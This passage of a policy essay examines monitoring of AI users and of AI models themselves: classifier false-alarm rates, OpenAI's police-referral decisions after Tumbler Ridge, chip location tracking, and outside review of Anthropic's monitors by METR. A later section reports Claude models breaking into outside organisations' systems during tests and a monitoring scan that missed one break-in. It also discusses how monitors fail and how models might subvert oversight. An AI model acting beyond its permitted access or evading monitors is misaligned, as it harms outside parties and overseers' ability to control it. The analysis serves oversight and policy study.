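| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 900 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50,000 | 90 | 0.18% |

About one query in 3,600 would have to be dangerous for half the refusals to be right. A different volume of queries would change the daily counts but not the percentages.

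Even the lowest share may be acceptable for a refusal, because a student who is wrongly refused an answer about chemistry can rephrase the question or look it up. That share would be less acceptable if a person had to review every refusal. Reviewing 50,000 conversations a day at two minutes each would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. If the company instead sent them all to the police, the police would receive nearly 50,000 harmless conversations every day.

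### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

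The decision was apparently not routine. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo (Owen and Hayes, 2026), says that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to contact Canadian police.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it learned of a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

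The classifier and the reviewers both identified this user, so a more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome. The rule for telling the police failed, and later so did the check for returning users. Without a referral, the police had no chance to try to prevent the attack, though nobody can know whether they would have succeeded.

### What OpenAI changed and what lawmakers want

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its referral criteria several months earlier. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She said that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it.

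The changes came "several months" before the letter of 26 February, which puts them before the attack. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have referred this one in time. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. In March, Solomon asked for a review of this kind. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), he wanted the company to reconsider whether to refer any of the messages it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP, Canada's national police.

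OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its systems raise an alarm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) lists the limits on what ChatGPT will discuss that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18, even without such signs, and to end conversations that show a fixation on violence.

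Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step and said its effect depends on the details. For police referrals, the important detail is how serious a risk must be before a company has to act.

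Without waiting for the bill, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September over the decision not to tell the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that the claims rely on California law and that no court has applied such a duty to warn to an AI company. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Separately, OpenAI is contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for its documents about the attack (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

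### The cost of telling the police more often

OpenAI has also faced the opposite criticism. In an earlier post about users in distress, it disclosed that it sends the conversations of people who seem to be planning harm to human reviewers, who may involve the police. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, reported that many users were furious to learn that the company scanned their chats and might report them.

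An invented example shows why both groups of critics have a point. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent content, and ten of them will later attack somebody. If it refers only those who describe a specific plan, it might send the police 100 names, including three of the ten attackers but missing the other seven. If it refers everyone it bans, the police get all ten, along with 9,990 people who would have hurt nobody.

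The harm to the other 9,990 could be serious, as it was for Mark. A case about violent talk can be harder to close than his, because the police have to predict what somebody will do. OpenAI points out that people also write about violence in fiction, in anger or after reading the news. If people who are frightened by their own thoughts expect a visit from the police, they may stop mentioning those thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

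OpenAI's old rule was probably too strict, since few people planning an attack will tell a chatbot their target, means and timing. Relaxing it is defensible as long as trained people read the conversation before anyone calls the police. A much lower threshold can lead to many unnecessary reports, as in Germany, where police find about half of NCMEC's reports irrelevant.

OpenAI made just over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day worldwide. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also did not break the figure down, so outsiders cannot tell how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which would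 be most useful if they included what the police found.

### Holding back a model until the monitor is ready

An AI company can also choose not to release a model when its monitor is too weak. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

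In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that this delay is meant to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values. Both the pause and the delay reflect a worry that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

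A classifier miss rate that was tolerable for one model may be too high for the next if the new model can give more dangerous help, because each attack that slips through does more damage. Anthropic already depends on such safeguards to decide who gets which model. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and made Mythos 5, a version without the strict misuse limits, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*.

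In his explanation, Amodei gave no figure for the standard and did not say which kinds of misuse the classifiers handled badly. They may have missed too many dangerous requests, refused too many harmless ones, or both. Cunningham and colleagues published good results in January, but these covered only weapons of mass destruction and a less capable model, so they do not contradict him. A classifier for hacking would face a different problem, because professional security testers ask many of the same questions as criminals.

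Postponing a launch normally costs a company sales, so the pause is better evidence than a promise that Anthropic takes its classifiers' weaknesses seriously. The cost may be smaller than it looks, though. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

An AI company can finish its monitor before it releases the model to the public. Governments that want to scan private messages do not have this option, because WhatsApp already had users long before anyone proposed scanning their messages.

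### How this compares with scanning phones

Monitoring a hosted model is technically easier than scanning a phone in most respects, but it is much harder to define what the monitor should find:

| | Scanner on a phone | Monitor of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to content | Needs new software on the device | The company already processes every prompt |
| Updates | Must reach every phone, and some never get them | Apply to every user at once |
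| Repeated attempts | The owner can test the scanner unobserved | The company can see the attempts and ban the user |
| Context | Often a single picture | The conversation and the account's history |
| Known examples | Millions of hashes of confirmed images | No agreed list for most dangerous requests |
| What a correct match means | The picture is illegal | The request may still have a lawful purpose |

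The company can already read the prompts, so the argument about encryption does not apply. The objection to searching everybody to find a few people still applies, and it may be stronger for chatbots than for cloud storage, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and worst moods.

AI companies have an advantage because they can watch a user's repeated attempts. Testers took 30 hours to find the hole in Anthropic's final system, and they could presumably keep trying without losing their accounts. A real attacker risks a ban with each failure. But a ban works only if the company recognises the same person when they return, and OpenAI did not recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Someone who is successfully kept out can also switch to another company's model.

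AI companies' biggest disadvantage is the lack of known examples to match against. A hash list works because each entry stands for one picture. AI companies can use the same lists for images that users upload, but two people can word the same question about a pathogen in completely different ways. Anthropic therefore writes rules about what is allowed and forbidden, and trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. The classifier can then recognise requests that nobody has made before, but the company chose the boundary it learns.

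Legitimate work often falls on both sides of that boundary. A vaccine researcher may need to know what makes a virus spread, and so might someone who wants to start an outbreak. The conversation may reveal which of them is asking, but the researcher has no particular reason to explain why they want to know, and the person planning an outbreak can pretend to be a researcher.

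## Should monitoring be built into AI chips and personal devices?

Requiring exported AI chips to report their location is easier to justify than requiring phones to scan messages, because it affects far fewer owners and reveals much less about them. Making chips report what they are used for is harder to justify, and putting monitors on people's own computers is harder still. Unlike monitoring of hosted models, all three would run on equipment that somebody else owns.

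As of 5 December 2026, the US Congress is close to passing a requirement for chips. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI processors to China, but officials have little way of knowing where a processor goes after export. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes the March indictment of a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

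### How a chip can report its location

The usual proposal for locating a chip is to have a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, send it a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away. Using several landmarks can narrow the area.

Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the method gives only a maximum distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is normally enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a licensed data centre from a warehouse across town.

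### What the Chip Security Act would require

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. A version put to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that August doubled the time allowed but still called for location verification. The bill changed more in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, its House sponsor, offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

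| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip before export | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| What exporters or others must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Possibly, any case in which the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
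| What officials would study for later | Checking what chips are used for, and changing how illicitly acquired chips work | Protection against tampering, and any other suitable method against unauthorised use |
| Chips covered | Advanced chips and computers under listed export categories | The same kinds of product, but only those for data centres |

The amendment would not necessarily require a company to track chips electronically. Inspectors could count them at the customer's site, or a reliable company could certify regularly that it still had them all. The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and customers, and could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

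The sponsors describe the bill's purpose narrowly. In *UNANIMOUS*, Huizenga presents it as a way to detect and prevent smuggling to unauthorised countries and users. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee that approved the bill in March, wants to be confident that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In his text, Cotton also suggested that better tracking might let allies receive larger shipments with fewer formalities.

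Huizenga's amendment has limits that Cotton's bill lacked, but one of them is loosely worded. Nothing in the amendment may be construed "to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops it from working outside a permitted area. That leaves open whether the Secretary could choose to require either, particularly as the Secretary may demand "enhanced" mechanisms after a later study. A company could challenge a kill switch requirement as a poor fit for a law about verifying where chips are. But the amendment could easily have barred the Secretary from requiring either feature. Lord Nash's British proposal for phones did set a firm limit, requiring software that could not be used to send data off the device.

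The bill is not yet law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one needed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though its final wording may differ from the June amendment.

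### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia already has software that does much of what the bill would require. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from communication delays and operating data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts.

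The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The tool is better evidence than Foster's recollection. However, customers who agree to tracking have little to hide, so results from their chips show little about how well tracking would work against smugglers, just as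 results from ordinary photographs show little about how well a scanner would work against offenders.

### Nvidia's argument about backdoors

Nvidia objects to built-in controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, Reber, argues that any hardware control that can disable a chip remotely is a single point of failure. Someone who found a flaw in the control could attack every machine containing the chip, and Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres.

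Reber cites the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. It would have encrypted telephone calls while giving the authorities a way to decrypt them. Matt Blaze, one of the researchers who found fundamental flaws in the chip, later co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, the critique of phone scanning by Abelson and colleagues. Both arguments are essentially that a thief or a hostile government can also use the access engineers build for a trusted party, and that the people exposed are mostly innocent.

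Nvidia's argument against the June amendment, though, is weaker than the cryptographers' argument against phone scanning. A kill switch has to accept a command from outside, and an intruder could send the same command. A location check only has to report where the chip is. Its software could still contain a flaw, but it doesn't need the power to shut the machine down or access to a customer's data. The amendment covers only data-centre products, so it would exclude most of the machines on Reber's list. His objection applies much better to the original bill, under which officials would have studied ways to alter chips that had been "illicitly acquired".

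Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes Reber's best-known line, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Even that line does not apply to a published location check, because a mechanism is not secret if a public regulation requires it and outsiders can examine how it works.

Reber also rejected a comparison with phone features such as "find my phone", because those are optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's own tool is no longer optional for neoclouds abroad, which can refuse it only by buying other chips. Its main remaining advantages over a government mandate are that Nvidia can withdraw it and that no law specifies how it must work.

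Part of the objection still holds, because buyers may distrust a chip that reports to a foreign government even if the reporting is harmless. They cannot easily confirm that the chip does nothing else. China's regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), and the company had to deny that any existed. Apple had the same difficulty when it tried to reassure users about a hash list they could not read. Huizenga's amendment partly accounts for the commercial risk by letting the Commerce Secretary waive the rules if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and other export powers have not solved the problem.

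### Fewer chips, fewer owners and less to reveal

Abelson and colleagues objected to searching the private content of everyone who owns a phone. Chip tracking would apply to companies that bought restricted equipment, usually knowing about the restrictions. It would reveal roughly where a machine is and who operates it. A data centre's location can be commercially sensitive, but it is much less private than a family's photographs.

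A larger share of alarms would also be correct for chip location checks than for message scanning, because smuggled chips are less rare than illegal messages. Suppose the government tracks a million exported chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. The mechanism raises an alarm when it can't confirm a chip's location. This happens for 90% of the smuggled chips, but also for 1% of the others, because of network faults or broken servers. The result is 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 48% are correct. A message scanner with the same error rates, looking for one illegal item in a million, would be right about once in 11,000 alarms.

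These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of smuggled chips. But the comparison holds for a wide range of shares. Even if only one chip in 1,000 were smuggled, about 8% of the alarms would be right. An inspector can also resolve thousands of alarms by visiting one data centre. The amendment would give companies reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they must report a failure, which should remove many of the false alarms caused by faults.

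The cryptographers' worry about later expansion does apply to chips, because software that reports a chip's location could report other things after an update. So far, though, the bill has narrowed. Between May 2025 and June 2026, its sponsors removed the study of what chips are used for and a passage that would have let officials add mechanisms to achieve any national security or foreign policy objective. The bill still contains the broad phrase about "any other method" against unauthorised use.

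### From where a chip is to what it does

A chip's location does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent a chip over the internet while it stays in a licensed data centre in Malaysia, and a location check would find nothing wrong.

The US government has responded to this by regulating which customers data centres can supply. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed an American licence to supply Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Centres already over the limit have until February 2027 to comply. Nvidia reportedly requires neoclouds to list their customers and each one's computing needs before it allocates chips.

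This approach adds nothing to the chip. It resembles the checks banks make on their clients. Its weakness is that it depends on people filling out paperwork honestly, so a false customer name could hide the real user.

"Workload verification", a phrase that Cotton's bill used but did not define, would go further by checking what the chip is computing. A mild form might require a customer to show only how much computing power it had used, or whether it was training a new model or running an existing one. A stronger form might examine the model or its data. These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and the data could include a hospital's patient records.

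The stronger form would largely remove the two main reasons for preferring chip tracking to phone scanning. The monitor would have access to content, and through a cloud company's customers it could affect millions of people who had never bought a chip. It would also have to judge purpose, and a long calculation does not show whether a biology model is for vaccines or weapons, just as Mark's photographs did not show that he had taken them for a doctor.

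### Models that run on the user's own machine

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a suitable computer can then download the model and run it without sending prompts to any company, so the developer cannot run a misuse classifier on those conversations, ban the user or call the police. Governments faced a similar blind spot when messaging apps adopted end-to-end encryption. In both cases, they can either accept the blind spot or put a monitor on the device.

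The Chip Security Act would not address this problem, because it concerns exported data-centre equipment, and the June amendment would impose nothing on machines inside the United States. The closest proposal to a monitor for local AI is the image-blocking software that Lord Nash and Jess Phillips want on British phones. The software could block an abuse image made by a model on the phone without inspecting the model, but it would do nothing about a request for help with a weapon or a fraud.

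Extending such a monitor to text would be a much larger step. A classifier would have to judge everything people typed to a model, including medical worries and violent fiction. If it reported what it found, it would have the worst features of phone scanning and a less reliable detector. If it only blocked answers, its mistakes would do less harm, but it would protect the public only from people who left it running on their own computers.

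Misuse is harder to discover with local AI than with messaging, where the recipient may be the victim and can report the message. A conversation with a local model has no other participant. But most misuse harms other people only when the result leaves the computer, as when somebody sends a fraudulent email, and ordinary investigation can start from there. Abuse images are the important exception, because making one can already harm the child whose picture it uses.

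For text, accepting the blind spot is therefore the better choice, at least while local models can do only limited damage. The developer's decision to publish the weights matters most, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Before publishing, the developer can test what the model would do without any monitor. If the results are unacceptable, it can keep the model on its own servers, which is a more reliable safeguard than software on millions of computers and requires no search of anybody's machine.

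### Encrypted AI services

An AI company can also design its system so that it can't read its users' prompts. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, so that its servers could process a request without Apple's staff having access to it. The user's device encrypts the request, and only a sealed part of the server can decrypt it.

Unlike an encrypted messaging server, which never decrypts the messages it carries, this server has to decrypt the requests it receives. The company could therefore run a misuse classifier next to the model, inside the sealed part of the server, and have it block dangerous requests without reporting them to anyone.

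Users would keep most of their privacy, and nobody would have to put a monitor on their devices. But the company's human reviewers could no longer clear a scientist whom the classifier kept refusing, or recognise a planned attack from a user's conversations over several months. If the classifier could send suspicious conversations out for review, users would be in the same position as people whose phones report them, and the service could no longer promise that nobody else would read their prompts.

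Even a classifier that only refuses requests would raise the trust problem Apple faced in 2021. Users would need a way to confirm that the sealed software sends nothing out and that the company has not changed what it looks for. Publishing the software would help with the first, but less with the second, because it is hard to tell from a trained model's weights what it will refuse.

### Could message-scanning rules reach robots?

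Some devices at home carry messages between people and also have cameras, microphones and AI. Akalin and Giaretta (2026), in *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, argue that the EU's proposed law against child sexual abuse could turn such robots into monitors. Neziha Akalin studies how people interact with robots, and the argument she and Alberto Giaretta make is mainly a legal one:

1. The proposal covers services that let people exchange information directly over a network, unless communication is only a minor extra feature.
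2. Some robots exist for exactly that purpose. A Swedish school, for example, lends absent pupils a small robot called AV1, which sits in the classroom and lets them take part from home. More than 1,600 were in use across Europe in December 2021.
3. The proposal also covers companies that store information at a user's request, such as a video note that a patient records for a carer.
4. Companies must assess and reduce the risk that abusers will use their services. Since no measure removes all the risk, regulators can always ask for more.
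5. Companies will therefore monitor widely to protect themselves, even though the Council has removed compulsory detection orders.

The first three steps are sound for robots like AV1 but less convincing for a household robot that mainly cleans or gives reminders, because its maker could argue that video calling is a minor extra. The fourth step is a fair reading of the text, and EFF has voiced a similar fear about scanning that is voluntary only in name. The fifth is a prediction, and a maker of classroom robots could reasonably find that its risk is low, since a pupil using AV1 talks to a teacher and classmates whom the school already knows.

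The exclusion of encrypted content from the EU talks removes part of the danger. If a robot's video call is end-to-end encrypted, the temporary rules give its maker no permission to scan it, and under the Council's wording the permanent law could not require the maker to open it. But the duty to assess risks remains, and the exclusion does not protect calls that the maker's server can read or a patient's video note stored there in readable form. For robots that handle content this way, the legal argument still holds almost entirely, though it supports only the possibility of server-side scanning for abuse material, which cloud storage companies already do.

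The paper's more alarming scenario does not follow from the proposal, with or without encryption. Akalin and Giaretta imagine Frank, a lonely old man whose care robot tells his healthcare provider when he jokes about skipping his pills and later refuses to open the door. Frank is talking to a machine, so this is not communication between people, and his pills have nothing to do with child abuse. A law that led to this would need a new purpose and a new definition of the services it covers. As a warning about scope creep, the story needs evidence that lawmakers want such an expansion, and the paper provides none.

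Their security argument depends on where the scanner would run. They cite researchers who found that the robot maker Unitree had shipped products with built-in keys that gave hidden access, which suggests that some robots are already poorly protected. Scanning stored video on a server would add little to that risk, but a scanner on the robot itself would add more. The leaked Irish proposal could make such a scanner lawful. An intruder who got in through a phone's scanner might see and hear the owner, while one who got in through a care robot's scanner might also be able to move the robot around the room.

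## Who can check AI monitoring from outside the company?

Outsiders reverse-engineered NeuralHash within two weeks of Apple's announcement because the software was already on their phones. AI companies keep their monitors on their own servers, so outsiders can examine one only if the company agrees or the law requires it to give them access. So far, nearly all outside checks have been done at the company's invitation.

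Much of it concerns monitoring the AI itself, whereas misuse classifiers monitor users. AI companies use models as agents to write software and run experiments on the companies' own systems, and they use automated monitors to look for signs that an agent has done something it should not. An outsider needs much the same information to judge either kind of monitoring.

### What an outsider would need

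| Information | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on real traffic | Laboratory tests do not show how many alarms are right | Anthropic has published how often its weapons classifiers refuse real queries, but not how many refusals were correct |
| Rules for escalation | They decide what follows a correct alarm | OpenAI has described its criteria for telling the police in general terms |
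| Samples of missed cases | They show what the monitor overlooks | A few incidents that companies disclosed or that ended in violence |
| Notice of changes | Old error rates may not apply to a new version | Occasional announcements, though OpenAI did not say exactly when it relaxed its referral criteria |

Missed cases are the hardest to get, because nobody has a list of them. Reading unflagged conversations at random would hardly help. If one conversation in a million is dangerous and the monitor catches 90% of those, only about one in ten million is a missed case. Someone who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one. They would learn more from conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold, from planted test cases, or from harm that came to light some other way.

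Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a miss of this kind. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had found the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with an outside evaluator, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January.

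Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The original scan failed because it did not cover the right transcripts. The scanner's error rate would not have revealed that, so outsiders also need to know how much of the activity a monitor covers. The second search is more reassuring, but finding four known cases is a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble each other more than any incidents the search missed.

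### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic illustrates how much an outsider can establish from a company's own account.

The review concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section assesses the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in settings where the model could do great damage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. The models covered include Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily.

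Simplified, Anthropic's argument has three parts:

1. The models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low, and severe misalignment that it has not discovered is either very unlikely or, if it appears only in some situations, unlikely to do much harm.
3. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it. Anthropic is less confident of this for a model with hidden misalignment that affects everything it does.

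An appendix describes the monitors, how Anthropic tested them, and their important limitations. The public gets a redacted version, which is still more than a bare assurance.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines whether Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the monitors for this review, which they call "relatively lightweight".

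Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The risk can be low even if the monitoring is poor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1% chance that the attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the monitors would miss it. The risk is then one in 2,000. If a more capable model would succeed half the time when nobody stopped it, the risk with the same monitors would be one in 40. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring works, and it may not hold for the next model.

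The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be justified, since describing what a monitor missed may help someone evade it. But these redactions made the monitoring look better than it was, and readers of the public report could not have discovered that without METR's review.

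Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments before publication led to minor changes, mostly to wording, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the outcome in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from models that automate AI research. It found the report's own evidence insufficient but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. If reviewers keep accepting a company's conclusions this way, the company has less reason to improve the evidence it publishes.

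### Access by permission

Five days before the October review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

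EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The right to redact still matters a great deal. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But it added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have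 to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Even with deeper access, METR did not agree with all of Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had concluded in its report that they had not, though with less confidence than before.

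Some critics think an arrangement like this cannot work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

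The published reviews are some evidence that METR is not too close to Anthropic, because METR sharply criticised the company's report while the company still held a veto. They are not evidence that METR has authority over Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could then do little except say so publicly.

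Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, is another possible check. The trust may request an external review of the risk report, but it had not done so for the August edition, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What the law can reach

Laws could make outside scrutiny depend less on a company's goodwill. Most of the relevant laws regulate what a company publishes about its safety practices and affect its AI monitoring only indirectly.

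| Law | Main duty or power | Does it reach the monitors? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Through the framework, and after some failures |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Through the framework, and after some failures |
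| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Probably only as far as the framework describes them |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Possibly directly |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But the law does not specify how a monitor must work or how many cases it may miss, so a company can use a weak monitor and still comply if it did not commit to a better one in its framework.

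California's duty to report incidents applies more directly to monitoring. Developers must report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state can learn of the deception through these reports, but only if the developer notices it.

Most failures to catch dangerous users would not be reportable under SB 53, which generally defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker would probably not be reportable. Anthropic's four break-ins probably wouldn't be either, because they injured nobody and resulted from a misconfigured test.

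New York's law gives companies less time to report. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Faster reporting helps the authorities respond to a failure, but it does not help them discover failures the company has missed.

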